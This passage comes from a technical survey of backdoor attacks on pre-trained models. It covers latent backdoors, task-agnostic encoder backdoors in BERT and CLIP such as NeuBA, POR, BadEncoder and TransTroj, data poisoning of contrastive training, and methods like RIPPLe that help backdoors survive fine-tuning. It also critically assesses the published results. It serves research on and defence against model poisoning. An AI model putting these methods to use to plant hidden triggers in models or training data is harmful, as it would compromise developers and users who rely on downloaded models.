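Students from infected teachers were slightly more accurate than students from clean teachers on digits, traffic signs and irises. On faces, their accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, so their error rate was more than three times as high (8.2% instead of 2.6%). Yao and colleagues call the accuracy of the two groups comparable, which is fair for every task except faces. Their conference slides include the claim that the attack does not compromise accuracy, directly above a table that marks the 5.6-point drop on faces.

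Accuracy also fell in other face experiments. Yao and colleagues set the match layer and the number of frozen layers to 14 or 15, and the infected teacher lowered the student's accuracy by 3.4 to 6.0 points from a clean baseline of 97.4% or 97.7%, depending on the number of frozen layers. The drop was smallest when the match was at layer 15. Matching at a later layer may therefore hide the backdoor better, but the backdoor then works only if the user freezes one more layer.

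The paper doesn't explain why accuracy fell for faces but not for irises. The attacker's retraining may be the reason. The original face teacher had learned from 2.6 million photographs, and the attacker retrained it on about 3,000 photographs of 31 people, which may have damaged features needed to recognize other faces. In the iris task, the attacker retrained the same network on about 8,000 images of irises, which probably made it more suitable for the student's task.

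A user who saw only the infected student might well accept its 91.8% accuracy on a task with 65 people. They would need to adapt a second, trustworthy teacher to learn that 97.4% was possible.

### Real photographs and future targets

In those four tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data. This favours the attacker, because the target's representation should be similar in both sets. Yao and colleagues therefore ran three more tests in which the pictures came from different sources.

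| Task | Attacker's pictures of the target | Student's training data | Success, several pictures | Success, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. traffic signs | Smartphone photographs of stop signs | A public dataset of U.S. signs | 100% | 67.1% |
| Irises | 5 crops from headshots found online | 160 smartphone photographs of 8 volunteers | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Politicians | 10 low-resolution headshots found online | 1,700 video frames of 13 people | 99.8% | 90.0% |

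The paper gives the number of stop-sign photographs as 10 in one place and 16 in another, but the difference hardly affects the result. Changing the source of the pictures weakened the attack very little, even though irises cropped from web photographs must have been poor substitutes for close-ups.

These tests use a realistic target but an unrealistic trigger. Yao and colleagues describe a sticker on a speed-limit sign that makes a self-driving car stop in the middle of the road, but the trigger in their experiments was a square of pixels added to the image. They also don't report the accuracy of students made from a clean teacher in these tests, so the backdoor's effect on accuracy is unknown.

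With a latent backdoor, unlike a classic one, an attacker can choose a target that no current model recognises and wait for someone to add it, as the politician test illustrates. Yao and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to impersonate a future U.S. president but doesn't know who will win. To cover several candidates, they put several backdoors into one teacher, each with its own trigger. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine, while the student's accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of matching so many triggers to their targets at once.

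### The layer-depth limit

The attack depends on the user leaving layers 1 to Kₜ unchanged. When Yao and colleagues placed the match at layer 14 of the face teacher, the backdoor worked in students that froze 14 or 15 layers but failed completely when the user trained any earlier layer. According to their slides, tuning the attacker's chosen layer is also enough to break the backdoor, as the lemma would suggest, because that layer's weights help produce the match.

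An attacker would like to place the match as early as possible, since users are least likely to retrain the early layers. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the earliest layers that worked well were the first fully connected layer for digits, faces and irises, and the last convolutional layer for traffic signs. At earlier layers, success fell sharply. They explain that representations in the convolutional layers are very large, around 25,000 numbers in the face model, and that the weight adjustment often failed to converge. They expect that an attacker with more data and computing power might do better.

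Early convolutional layers probably pose another obstacle, which computing power would not remove, because each of their neurons receives input from only a small patch of the image. A square in the bottom right corner can't affect neurons that cover the top left, whatever the weights are, so it can't make the whole representation match the target's. A fully connected layer combines information from the entire image, which would explain why the attack starts to work around that layer. A trigger spread over the whole image would avoid this obstacle but would be harder to place on a real object.

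A user could defend against the attack by tuning more layers than the teacher's instructions recommend, but Yao and colleagues argued that this is impractical for most users. People use transfer learning because they have little data, and a network with too many adjustable weights will memorise a small dataset instead of learning from it. In their face experiment, the student's clean accuracy fell as the user tuned more layers. The user also doesn't know Kₜ, so they would have to tune every layer to be certain of including it. As a compromise, Yao and colleagues suggested estimating the earliest layer that a realistic attacker could use and tuning from that layer onward.

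The size of layer 14 strengthens the reply for the face model. The layer connects about 25,000 inputs to 4,096 neurons, so it holds roughly 100 million weights, while the two layers above it hold about 17 million in the student. Tuning three layers instead of two would therefore require the user to train about seven times as many weights on the same 6,000 photographs.

### Is scarce data still a good reason to freeze layers?

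Li repeated the argument unchanged in 2023, but it now applies less widely. The huge layer 14 is particular to the VGG family. Later designs such as ResNet have no fully connected layer of that size, so tuning a little deeper doesn't multiply the number of trainable weights in the same way.

Low-rank adapters weaken the argument further, because they let a user with little data adjust many layers with little compute. An adapter at or below layer Kₜ changes the representation there, so the lemma no longer applies even though the original weights stay fixed. Yao and colleagues tested only freezing and ordinary tuning, so we can't assume their 0% result holds for adapters. A small shift in the representation might leave triggered images well inside the region the student assigns to the target.

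Many users also still freeze whole sections of a model to save memory and time, or to let several applications share one encoder. The developer mentioned earlier, who froze Florence-2's image encoder and trained only its language part, would have perfectly preserved any match inside that encoder. For such users, the conditions of the lemma hold as well as they did in 2019, however much data they have.

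A student's frozen layers may not stay frozen either. According to the study of periodically updated models described earlier, which is also a chapter of Li's thesis, enough clean training removes a backdoor completely. However, the proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which deep networks don't have, and the experiments use classic backdoors. Still, an attacker who plants a backdoor years before its target becomes valuable is relying on nobody tuning the lower layers in the meantime.

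### Choosing neurons that retraining leaves alone

An attacker who expects some retraining can also try to choose neurons that it won't change much. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, relied on the zero gradient described in the previous section, which keeps retraining from changing neurons that don't activate on clean images.

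However, a user can delete completely silent neurons without losing accuracy, which is the idea behind pruning defences. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that were quiet but useful enough that deleting them would hurt the model. They retrained the network on clean public data and checked that the weights of these neurons had hardly changed. They then designed a trigger that activates the chosen neurons strongly, and trained the connections from those neurons to the output. They did not use the teacher's original training data.

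They tested the attack on a face model, two models that classify heartbeats from electrocardiograms, and one that detects tumours in brain scans. The table compares their method of selecting neurons with random selection, on data from the same source as the model's training data.

| Model | Success, selected neurons | Success, random neurons | Clean accuracy, selected neurons | Clean accuracy, random neurons |
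|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 95.4% | 48.2% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Heartbeats | 93.3% | 45.1% | 77.6% | 75.9% |

The abstract gives much higher accuracies, 98.4% for images and 97.2% for heartbeats. These appear to be relative to the unmodified models, because the reported losses in the corresponding tests are 1.6% and 2.8%.

The selection method clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't establish that it helped by resisting retraining. Wang and colleagues report that the trigger raised the selected neuron's activation from 0 to about 100, while the random neuron didn't respond to its trigger. A backdoor built on a neuron that the trigger can't activate would do badly even if nobody retrained the model. Separating the two effects would require random neurons that respond equally well to their triggers, and measurements before and after clean retraining. Wang and colleagues give no separate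 result for clean retraining, and combine it with pruning when they discuss defences.

Wang and colleagues' method also protects a different part of the backdoor, by keeping the detector's weights in place. This helps when the student keeps the teacher's classes and output layer. If the user replaces that layer, the attacker loses control of the answer, as in the toy example. Wang and colleagues recognise that the attacker could keep control if the trigger produced a representation matching the target's at the last frozen layer, and they cite this as a reason why attacks on teachers can work. But the training they describe ties the trigger to an output label, and their experiments appear to measure success on classes that the altered models already had.

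Wang and colleagues use neurons that clean data rarely activates, so that training won't change them. A latent backdoor instead needs the neurons that clean images of the target activate, so that the student learns to associate them with the target's label. Those neurons receive gradients whenever the user trains their layer, so only freezing that layer keeps them unchanged.

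## How can a backdoor work on tasks its author never saw?

An attacker who plants a latent backdoor has to choose a class that the student will contain and retrain the teacher on a temporary task that resembles the student's. This is feasible against one department's door camera. It is much harder with an encoder, a pre-trained model that outputs representations for other models to build on. BERT, a language encoder that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words in ordinary text, so it has no task labels. One user adds an output layer that separates spam from legitimate email, another adds one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a third adds one that picks out the names of people and places. An attacker who tampers with BERT doesn't have the labels or the data for any of these tasks.

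Researchers call a backdoor task-agnostic if it is designed to work on tasks its author never saw. Some attacks make the trigger produce a fixed representation that the attacker picks arbitrarily. This can disturb any classification task, but the attacker has little control over the label, which depends on each student's training. Other attacks make the trigger produce the representation of real examples of some class, such as trucks, so that any student that recognises trucks will label triggered inputs "truck". This gives the attacker control over the label, but only in tasks that include the class.

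### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an encoder turns each image into two numbers, (a, b). Cat photographs land near (3, 1) and dog photographs near (1, 2). A user freezes the encoder and trains an output layer to tell cats from dogs, which amounts to drawing a straight line between the two groups. One training run might produce the line 2a − b = 2.5. Another run, starting from different random weights, might produce a − b = 0.5. In both cases, the output layer labels an image "cat" when the left side of the equation is larger than the right. Both lines separate the clean photographs.

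The table shows the label each student gives to a triggered image, depending on where the trigger sends it.

| Representation of the triggered image | Student with the line 2a − b = 2.5 | Student with the line a − b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Cat | Dog |
| (−5, −5) | Dog | Dog |
| (5, −5) | Cat | Cat |
| (−5, 5) | Dog | Dog |
| (1.1, 1.9), close to real dogs | Dog | Dog |

No clean photograph lies near (5, 5), so the training data do not determine which side of the line that point falls on, and the two students classify it differently. An attacker can compensate by planting several triggers, each mapped to its own point. With triggers for all four corners, at least one trigger produces each label in each student, but the attacker has to query the finished student to find out which trigger produces which label.

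The point (1.1, 1.9) doesn't depend on that kind of luck. It works like a latent backdoor. A student model that recognises dogs should also label it "dog", but the attacker can't predict what label a student that classifies vehicles would give it.

The example assumes a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning can move the triggered images as well as the line.

### Arbitrary points

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, introduced an attack of this kind called NeuBA. They trained an encoder to minimise

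L_pre + D(f(x′), v)

L_pre is the ordinary pre-training loss, which keeps the encoder useful. As before, x′ is an input with the trigger and D is a distance. f(x′) is the encoder's output and v is the arbitrary vector. They planted six triggers in each model and chose vectors far apart, for the same reason an attacker in the example would want several corners.

The experiments covered two text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and two image models, VGG-16 and ViT (a vision transformer). After the backdoor was inserted, every weight was fine-tuned on two-class tasks: sentiment, toxicity and spam for text, and waste sorting, cats versus dogs, and a pair of traffic signs for images. Attack success rates were 91.9% to 100% for text and 100% for images, while performance on clean inputs stayed within half a point of a clean model's. These rates can't be compared with a success rate before fine-tuning,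 because the attack has no target label until a user adds an output layer.

These figures describe the best trigger for each label, so they show what an attacker can achieve by trying all six triggers. Zhang and colleagues found that the same trigger could produce different labels depending on the random seed used in fine-tuning, as (5, 5) does in the example. In a VGG model with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations, all the triggers produced the same label in two of the three image tasks, so an attacker could not have used them to get the other label.

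Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, developed a similar attack, usually called POR after its "predefined output representations". BERT produces a representation for every word or word fragment in a text, plus one for a special classification token that most users feed to their output layer. For a text containing the trigger, the attack minimises

D(T₀, v) + Σᵢ D(Tᵢ, Rᵢ)

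T₀ is the classification token's representation, and v is again an arbitrary vector. The Tᵢ are the other tokens' representations, and the Rᵢ are those that an untouched copy of BERT produces for the same text. When the text contains a trigger, the attack therefore changes only the representation that the classifier will read. For text without a trigger, it keeps all the representations close to the untouched copy's.

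To reach as many labels as possible, Shen and colleagues gave different triggers opposite vectors. An output layer that computes the class scores Wv + B for a vector v computes −Wv + B for −v. With two classes, this usually flips the predicted label unless B outweighs Wv. The second student in the example is an exception because a − b is 0 for both (5, 5) and (−5, −5), so both get the label "dog".

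They then fine-tuned BERT on tasks with more than two classes and counted how many labels at least one trigger could produce. Eight triggers placed at corners of the representation space covered 95% of the labels in a four-class news task, averaged over ten runs. On a nine-class YouTube task, the same eight triggers covered 67.8%, or about six labels, and sixteen triggers covered 82%. Coverage measures whether some trigger can produce a label, not how reliably it does so in real sentences. It also falls as the number of classes grows, a serious limitation for an attacker who wants one particular label.

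Shen and colleagues measured reliability by counting how many times they had to insert a trigger into a text to change the student's answer. In a comparison with five triggers, the average was one insertion for 23-word film-review sentences and about six for 884-word emails. They had fine-tuned these students on 8,000 examples. With more fine-tuning, most triggers began to weaken at around 128,000 examples, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Shen and colleagues argued that the typical user would not train enough to remove the backdoor by accident, because most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples.

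Shen and colleagues also tested the BERT model that Zhang and colleagues had released. One of its six triggers succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average was 31.0%, compared with 78.3% for the same symbols planted by POR, the competing attack that Shen and colleagues were promoting. Their result doesn't contradict the original one, because Zhang and colleagues reported the best trigger for each label. A model with one excellent trigger and five poor ones can look strong by that measure.

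The two groups reached different conclusions about which triggers survive. Zhang and colleagues found that words appearing in the fine-tuning data made much worse triggers than words absent from it, with average success below 20% on the spam task. Shen and colleagues found that the most frequent word they tested, "the", survived better than most rarer ones, while "great" and "bad" stopped working after fine-tuning on product reviews. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles words that matter to the task, and "the" doesn't indicate whether a customer was satisfied. If so, frequency alone is a poor guide to which triggers survive, and the same trigger could work in a spam filter but fail in a sentiment classifier.

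### Scrambling the representation

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, did not choose a destination for triggered inputs at all. They continued BERT's fill-in-the-blank training, but gave it random words as the correct answers whenever a sentence contained a trigger. In symbols, the training minimises

Σ ℓ(F(s), w) + Σ ℓ(F(s′), u)

where s is a clean sentence, w its missing word, s′ a sentence with a trigger, and u a random word. The idea is that BERT will learn to produce a useless representation when a trigger is present, and that any student will then make mistakes.

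The attack is therefore untargeted, and Chen and colleagues measured it by the loss in performance on ten language tasks after fine-tuning. On text containing a trigger, a sentiment classifier fine-tuned from the backdoored BERT was 51.3% accurate, compared with 92.2% for one fine-tuned from the clean BERT. A name-recognition system's score fell from 88.0 to 40.9 points. Question answering declined least, with one of its scores falling from 75.0 to 60.9.

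The clean student is an important control because a trigger can lower scores even without a backdoor. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 54.2 on clean text but only 32.3 on text containing a trigger, presumably because a stray nonsense word makes a sentence ungrammatical. The backdoored student scored 0 on text containing a trigger. The score is a correlation, so 0 is what random guessing would produce, not worse than random guessing as Chen and colleagues describe it.

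A model that gives every sentence the same answer also scores 0, and other results suggest that this is what happened. On a paraphrase detection task with the trigger present, the backdoored student identified none of the paraphrases but still got 31.6% of the pairs right. About that share of the pairs are not paraphrases, so it seems to have answered "no" every time. Scrambled training may therefore give triggered texts similar representations after all, though not ones the attacker chose.

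Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the missing word with its antonym, and the backdoor did not transfer. They suggest that antonyms fit the same contexts ("the film was good", "the film was bad"), so training on them barely changes the representation. A student inherits only the representation, so teaching the model wrong answers during pre-training helps the attacker only if it changes the representation. *UOR* (2023), a later paper on attacks of this type, separates BadPre from NeuBA and POR because BadPre's main effect is disruption. It describes NeuBA and POR as the only widely transferable task-agnostic backdoors for language models at the time.

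### Imitating a real class

To choose the label in advance, the attacker needs to know something about the student's task. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, assumed that the attacker can guess one class it will contain and find at least one picture of that class online, called a reference image. This is close to the latent backdoor, but the attack works on the encoder directly and needs no labelled images of the student's other classes. It maximises

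S(f*(x′), f*(r)) + λ₁ · S(f*(r), f(r)) + λ₂ · S(f*(x), f(x))

Here f is the clean encoder, f* the backdoored one, x an ordinary image, x′ the same image with the trigger, and r the reference image. S is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The first term makes the embeddings of triggered images similar to the reference image's embedding. The second keeps the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder gave it, so that students still recognise the image, and the third does the same for ordinary images.

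Removing any of the three terms weakened the attack. In one test, it succeeded 99.7% of the time with all three, 59.2% without the second, and less than 10% without the first or without the third. Removing the third term also reduced the student's clean accuracy from about 76% to 50%, and the student no longer recognised the reference image.

Jia and colleagues tested small encoders they trained themselves, one that Google trained on ImageNet photographs, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. In every case the encoder stayed frozen and the user trained a small classifier on its output. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, followed in brackets by the rate for the same trigger against a classifier trained on a clean encoder's output.

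| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, trained on the CIFAR-10 images | 98.6 (2.8) | 99.1 (37.5) | 99.7 (10.4) |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 98.9 (5.5) | 99.9 (32.3) | 99.99 (10.2) |
| CLIP | 99.3 (5.4) | 99.99 (20.8) | 99.8 (10.0) |

The clean students' results for house numbers are high because the target, the digit one, is the most common class in that dataset. The backdoor still accounts for most of the effect there.

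CLIP can also classify images without further training, by comparing an image's representation with those of captions such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor still worked at least 99.8% of the time. But on house numbers, CLIP without the backdoor was only 11.7% accurate and already gave the target label to 53.6% of triggered images. A success rate near 100% means little on that task, because nobody would use such an inaccurate classifier.

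Accuracy on clean inputs mostly changed by less than a percentage point. The exception was house numbers, where classifiers built on the small backdoored encoders were roughly 8 to 11 points more accurate than those built on the clean ones. A user choosing between the two encoders by accuracy on this task would have picked the backdoored one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the encoder's features for these cluttered images.

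The attack depends heavily on the reference image. Of three pictures of trucks, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, while the others gave 11.6% and 0.2%. The student had misclassified those two, so it misclassified the triggered images too. Using all three pictures raised the success rate to 99.2%, so an attacker can largely avoid the problem by using several.

### When the user fine-tunes the encoder

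Those results are all for frozen encoders. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the user trains every weight. They compared their own attack, TransTroj, with BadEncoder and NeuBA on three image encoders, and fine-tuned each encoder on six tasks, including traffic signs, pet breeds and everyday objects. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates over the six tasks, in per cent.

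| Encoder | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.0–81.3 | 2.9–13.7 | 98.7–100 |
| VGG-11 | 3.8–75.1 | 48.7–63.9 | 91.5–100 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1–0.4 | 56.3–82.0 | 99.4–100 |

BadEncoder fell below 10% in 13 of the 18 cases. Its designers had never claimed that it would survive full fine-tuning, but its better results on frozen encoders show how much it relied on freezing. NeuBA did far worse than in its original tests, which had only two classes per task. Wang, Liu and colleagues had to extend it to handle up to 256. It was weakest on ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation, the technique that had already caused trouble for Zhang and colleagues. The agreement with that earlier finding makes the comparison more credible, although the comparison comes from the designers of the winning attack.

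TransTroj imitates a real class, as BadEncoder does, but its designers distinguish two kinds of similarity between triggered images and that class:

S(f(x′), f(r)) > ε₁ and S(f*(x′), f*(r)) > ε₂

The first condition, which Wang, Liu and colleagues call "pre-indistinguishability", is that the clean encoder f must already give a triggered image a representation similar to that of an image from the target class, such as a dog. They meet it by designing the trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, for that encoder and class. The second condition, "post-indistinguishability", concerns the backdoored encoder f*, which they train to bring the two representations closer still while leaving the representations of clean images unchanged. The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ set how similar the representations must be.

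Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the first kind of similarity, so they go too far in writing that fine-tuning leaves it unaltered because it does not depend on the backdoor. They give a better reason to expect it to last elsewhere in the paper. Clean training does nothing to preserve the response to an arbitrary trigger such as a white square. But if the trigger activates features that the encoder uses for dogs, and the student's task includes dogs, then training on clean photographs of dogs favors keeping those features. This also fits what happened to "great" and "bad" in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Those words appeared in the user's data with meanings that opposed the backdoor, whereas the dog photographs support it.

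To test the idea, Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the second stage of training but replaced the designed trigger with others. They used a ResNet-18 encoder, "sunflower" as the target, and three object image datasets as the tasks. The figures are percentage success rates after full fine-tuning.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 68.8 | 10.9 | 6.3 |
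| Wave pattern | 1.4 | 90.6 | 74.7 |
| Random noise | 1.5 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| Designed for the encoder and target | 100 | 98.7 | 98.8 |

The designed trigger was the only one that worked on all three tasks, so similarity in the clean encoder evidently helps. The erratic results for the patch and the wave pattern show that training alone sometimes produces a backdoor that survives, but an attacker cannot rely on it.

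Like the computed triggers of latent backdoors, TransTroj's designed trigger needs testing on students of a clean encoder. Jia and colleagues ran such a test for BadEncoder, but Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report one for TransTroj. We therefore can't tell how much of TransTroj's success comes from tampered weights that survived fine-tuning, and how much from a trigger that would have worked without them. A user who replaced a suspicious encoder with a trustworthy copy of the same model would remove only the effect of the tampered weights.

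A further experiment with CLIP comes closest to comparing a backdoor before and after adaptation. The backdoored CLIP gave the target label to 100% of triggered images on all three object collections, both when used directly with captions and when the user froze the encoder and trained a classifier on top. After full fine-tuning, success was between 98.9% and 100%. Clean accuracy usually fell only slightly in the main tests, but the drop reached 3.5 points for pet breeds on ViT and VGG-11.

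Wang, Liu and colleagues describe TransTroj as fully task-agnostic and NeuBA as only partially so, because the arbitrary vector NeuBA uses may not produce the label the attacker wants. But TransTroj, unlike NeuBA, requires the student's task to include the target class. An attacker who only wants spam filters to fail, whatever their labels, would find NeuBA more useful.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current encoders. Wang, Liu and colleagues presented their work in 2025, but all the encoders they attacked date from 2021 or earlier, as do those in the earlier papers. Fine-tuning the encoder may also partly remove some backdoors, as *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) acknowledges of its own attack, which extends backdoored encoders to tasks such as object detection.

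### Poisoning the data instead of the weights

In the attacks described so far, the attacker tampers with an encoder's weights before the user downloads it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that an attacker can get a similar result by adding images to an honest developer's training data. Models like CLIP are an attractive target because they learn from enormous collections of captioned images gathered from the internet with little or no human review.

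CLIP-style training is a form of contrastive learning. It uses one encoder for images and another for text, and adjusts both so that an image and its own caption have similar representations, while mismatched images and captions have dissimilar ones. The attacker adds the set

P = {(x′, c)}

in which each x′ is a different image with the trigger on it, and each c is a caption that mentions the target class. If the captions are all about basketball, training pulls triggered images toward the representations of basketball captions. Photographs of basketball are already there, so the attacker ends up imitating a real class, as in BadEncoder.

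An attacker who poisons the training data has less control than one who edits the weights, because training could also fit a poisoned image-caption pair by changing the text encoder and leaving the triggered image's embedding unchanged. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, reasoning that training would more easily move the embeddings of one kind of image than those of all the captions.

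In one experiment, researchers trained CLIP-style models on a public collection of 3 million captioned images. Poisoning 0.01% of the images, about 300, was enough for the trigger to produce the target label about half the time when a model classified images by matching them to captions, without further training. The model's embeddings of two unrelated images had an average similarity of 0.78 when both contained the trigger, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. Just three poisoned examples made the model misclassify one particular image, with no trigger, in 40% of attempts. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images.

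A 50% success rate is well below the figures for BadEncoder and TransTroj, but an attacker who poisons data doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a tampered model. The developer trains the encoder, and users get it from a source they have good reason to trust. Checking that the file came from that developer would not protect them.

A backdoor that works when the model compares images with captions may still fail in a student model. Carlini and Terzis also froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output, and found that this classifier could resist the trigger even when the original model did not. They did not settle why, but possibly the poisoned pairs move triggered images toward captions, while the classifier learns its boundaries from photographs, whose representations differ somewhat from those of their captions. A triggered image might then be close enough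 to the word "basketball" for the original model to match them, but too far from pictures of basketballs for the classifier to label it as one.

Researchers have since tried to make poisoned data more effective. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) traces several of the resulting attacks to Carlini and Terzis's work. Some use a trigger designed to influence the representation directly, as TransTroj does, and others target models that many participants train together.

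## What lets a backdoor survive when every weight is updated?

Freezing layers protects a latent backdoor because the weights that produce it don't change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the backdoor survives only if the updates that help the user's task do little harm to the network's response to the trigger. Researchers have found several ways to make this happen, and a short calculation explains most of them.

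### One step of clean training

The backdoor loss, L_b, is the network's average error on triggered inputs, counting the attacker's chosen output as correct, so it is low while the backdoor works. Its gradient, g_b, has one entry for every weight. If the weights shift by small amounts δ, L_b changes by about g_b · δ, the sum of each entry of g_b times the matching shift.

The user trains only on clean data, so each step follows the gradient of the clean loss, g_c. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, the shift is δ = −ηg_c. Substituting this into g_b · δ gives

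change in L_b ≈ −η g_b · g_c

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this approximation in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* to design a backdoor for language models. If both gradients have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. If η is 0.1 and the cosine is −0.3, the estimated change in the backdoor's loss is −0.1 × (−0.3) = +0.03, so a step of clean training weakens the backdoor. If the cosine is +0.6, the change is −0.06, so the step strengthens the backdoor even though the user has never seen the trigger.

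The silent neuron in the earlier toy example has a clean gradient of zero, so it contributes nothing to the dot product. Backdoors may often contribute almost nothing to it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified perpendicular backdoor and clean gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

The approximation treats the backdoor loss as linear, which is accurate only for very small steps. The next term in the expansion is (η²/2) g_cᵀHg_c, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_b. When g_c has length 1, g_cᵀHg_c is the curvature of the backdoor loss in the direction of the user's step. A curvature of 4 adds 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, so the loss falls by 0.04 instead of 0.06. A curvature of 20 adds 0.10, so the loss rises by 0.04, even though the cosine is still +0.6.

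Curvature matters most when the attacker has trained the backdoor well. At a minimum of the backdoor loss L_b, its gradient g_b is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and a small step can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged. After a step along −g_c, the backdoor gradient is about −ηHg_c, where H is the Hessian of L_b. Its dot product with g_c is −η g_cᵀHg_c, which is negative wherever the curvature along g_c is positive. The two gradients then conflict, and another step in the same direction raises L_b further.

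A rising loss doesn't disable the backdoor immediately, however. In a two-class task, a triggered input still receives the target label as long as the network gives that label a probability above 0.5, which corresponds to a loss below about 0.69. If the loss rises by 0.03 per step, a backdoor that starts at a loss of 0.01 would last for 22 steps, and one that starts at 0.5 would last for six.

### Penalising conflict

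Kurita and colleagues called their method RIPPLe. The attacker trains the released model to minimise

L_b + λ · max(0, −g_b · g_c)

RIPPLe's second term penalises conflict between the gradients but doesn't reward alignment. When the dot product is −0.3, the penalty is 0.3λ, and when it is zero or positive there is no penalty. Since the attacker can't see the user's training data, they must estimate g_c from a public dataset for the same task, or from a related one.

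Kurita and colleagues also used a technique they called embedding surgery. BERT first converts each word into a vector. Before applying RIPPLe, they replaced the trigger word's vector with an average of the vectors for words associated with the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive review. Fine-tuning barely changes the trigger's vector because the word is rare and hardly ever appears in the user's data.

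They tested the attack on BERT by fine-tuning every weight to classify film reviews. The baseline was a BadNets-style backdoor, trained on triggered and clean examples without the penalty. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the trigger caused the model to classify as positive. The "faster" columns are for a user who multiplied the learning rate by 2.5 and used smaller batches.

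| Attacker's data | BadNets, standard | RIPPLe, standard | RIPPLe with surgery, standard | BadNets, faster | RIPPLe, faster | RIPPLe with surgery, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |

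Models without a backdoor made the same mistake on 4.2% of triggered reviews with standard training and 6.3% with faster training.

With standard training, the classic backdoor survived completely in three of the four cases. This doesn't contradict the Swedish traffic-sign results, because the attacker and the user here had the same task and the same two labels. In those three cases, the penalty mainly improved clean accuracy, which was 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than with BadNets.

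The penalty alone was unreliable under faster training, which is a harder test. RIPPLe did better than BadNets with two of the attacker's datasets and worse with the other two. Embedding surgery helped more consistently. When Kurita and colleagues combined it with BadNets, attack success was between 29.0% and 57.2%. Adding the penalty, by using RIPPLe instead of BadNets, raised success by 12 to 24 points in three cases but did not raise it in the Amazon case.

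Raising the learning rate weakened the backdoor most. It reduced the combined method's success from 100% to 65.0%, while using smaller batches alone reduced it only to 99.7%. The calculation above may explain this, since multiplying η by 2.5 multiplies the first-order term by 2.5 but the curvature term by 6.25, and RIPPLe does nothing about curvature. Kurita and colleagues concluded that training at a learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable could be an effective defence, though in these tests it also lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points.

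Spam filtering was the hardest task to attack. Even when the attacker had the user's own data, RIPPLe let through only 0.4% of triggered spam, the same as a filter with no backdoor. Adding surgery raised this to 57.8%. BadNets let through 97.1%, but the filter's score on clean email fell from 99.0 to 41.0. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it contains obvious signs, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

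### Using weights that move less

The dot product g_b · g_c is a sum over all the weights, so an attacker can also reduce the conflict by putting the backdoor where the entries of g_c are small. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) puts it in BERT's early layers, because earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes the later ones.

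An ordinary backdoor is trained through the model's final output, and they argued that this leaves most of it in the later layers. They therefore applied the same small classifier to the representation at every layer and minimised

Σᵢ [ℓ(C(h′ᵢ), yₜ) + ℓ(C(hᵢ), y)]

Here h′ᵢ and hᵢ are the representations of the triggered and clean text at layer i, C is the shared classifier, yₜ is the target label and y is the true one. The printed formula assigns the target label to the clean text, which must be a mistake. Because C has to predict the target label from even the first layer's representation of triggered text, the backdoor can't depend only on later layers.

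Latent backdoors worked poorly in the early layers of image networks because each neuron there responds to only a small patch of the image. In BERT, every layer can combine information from the whole text, so the trigger can affect the representation used for classification from the first layer onward.

Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the models on film reviews at a learning rate two to five times the usual range. The layerwise backdoor succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe, 12.0% for BadNets and 8.9% for a model with no backdoor. All three backdoors worked well at the lower learning rate that Kurita and colleagues used as standard. The comparison left out embedding surgery, so it doesn't show whether the layerwise method beats the strongest version of RIPPLe.

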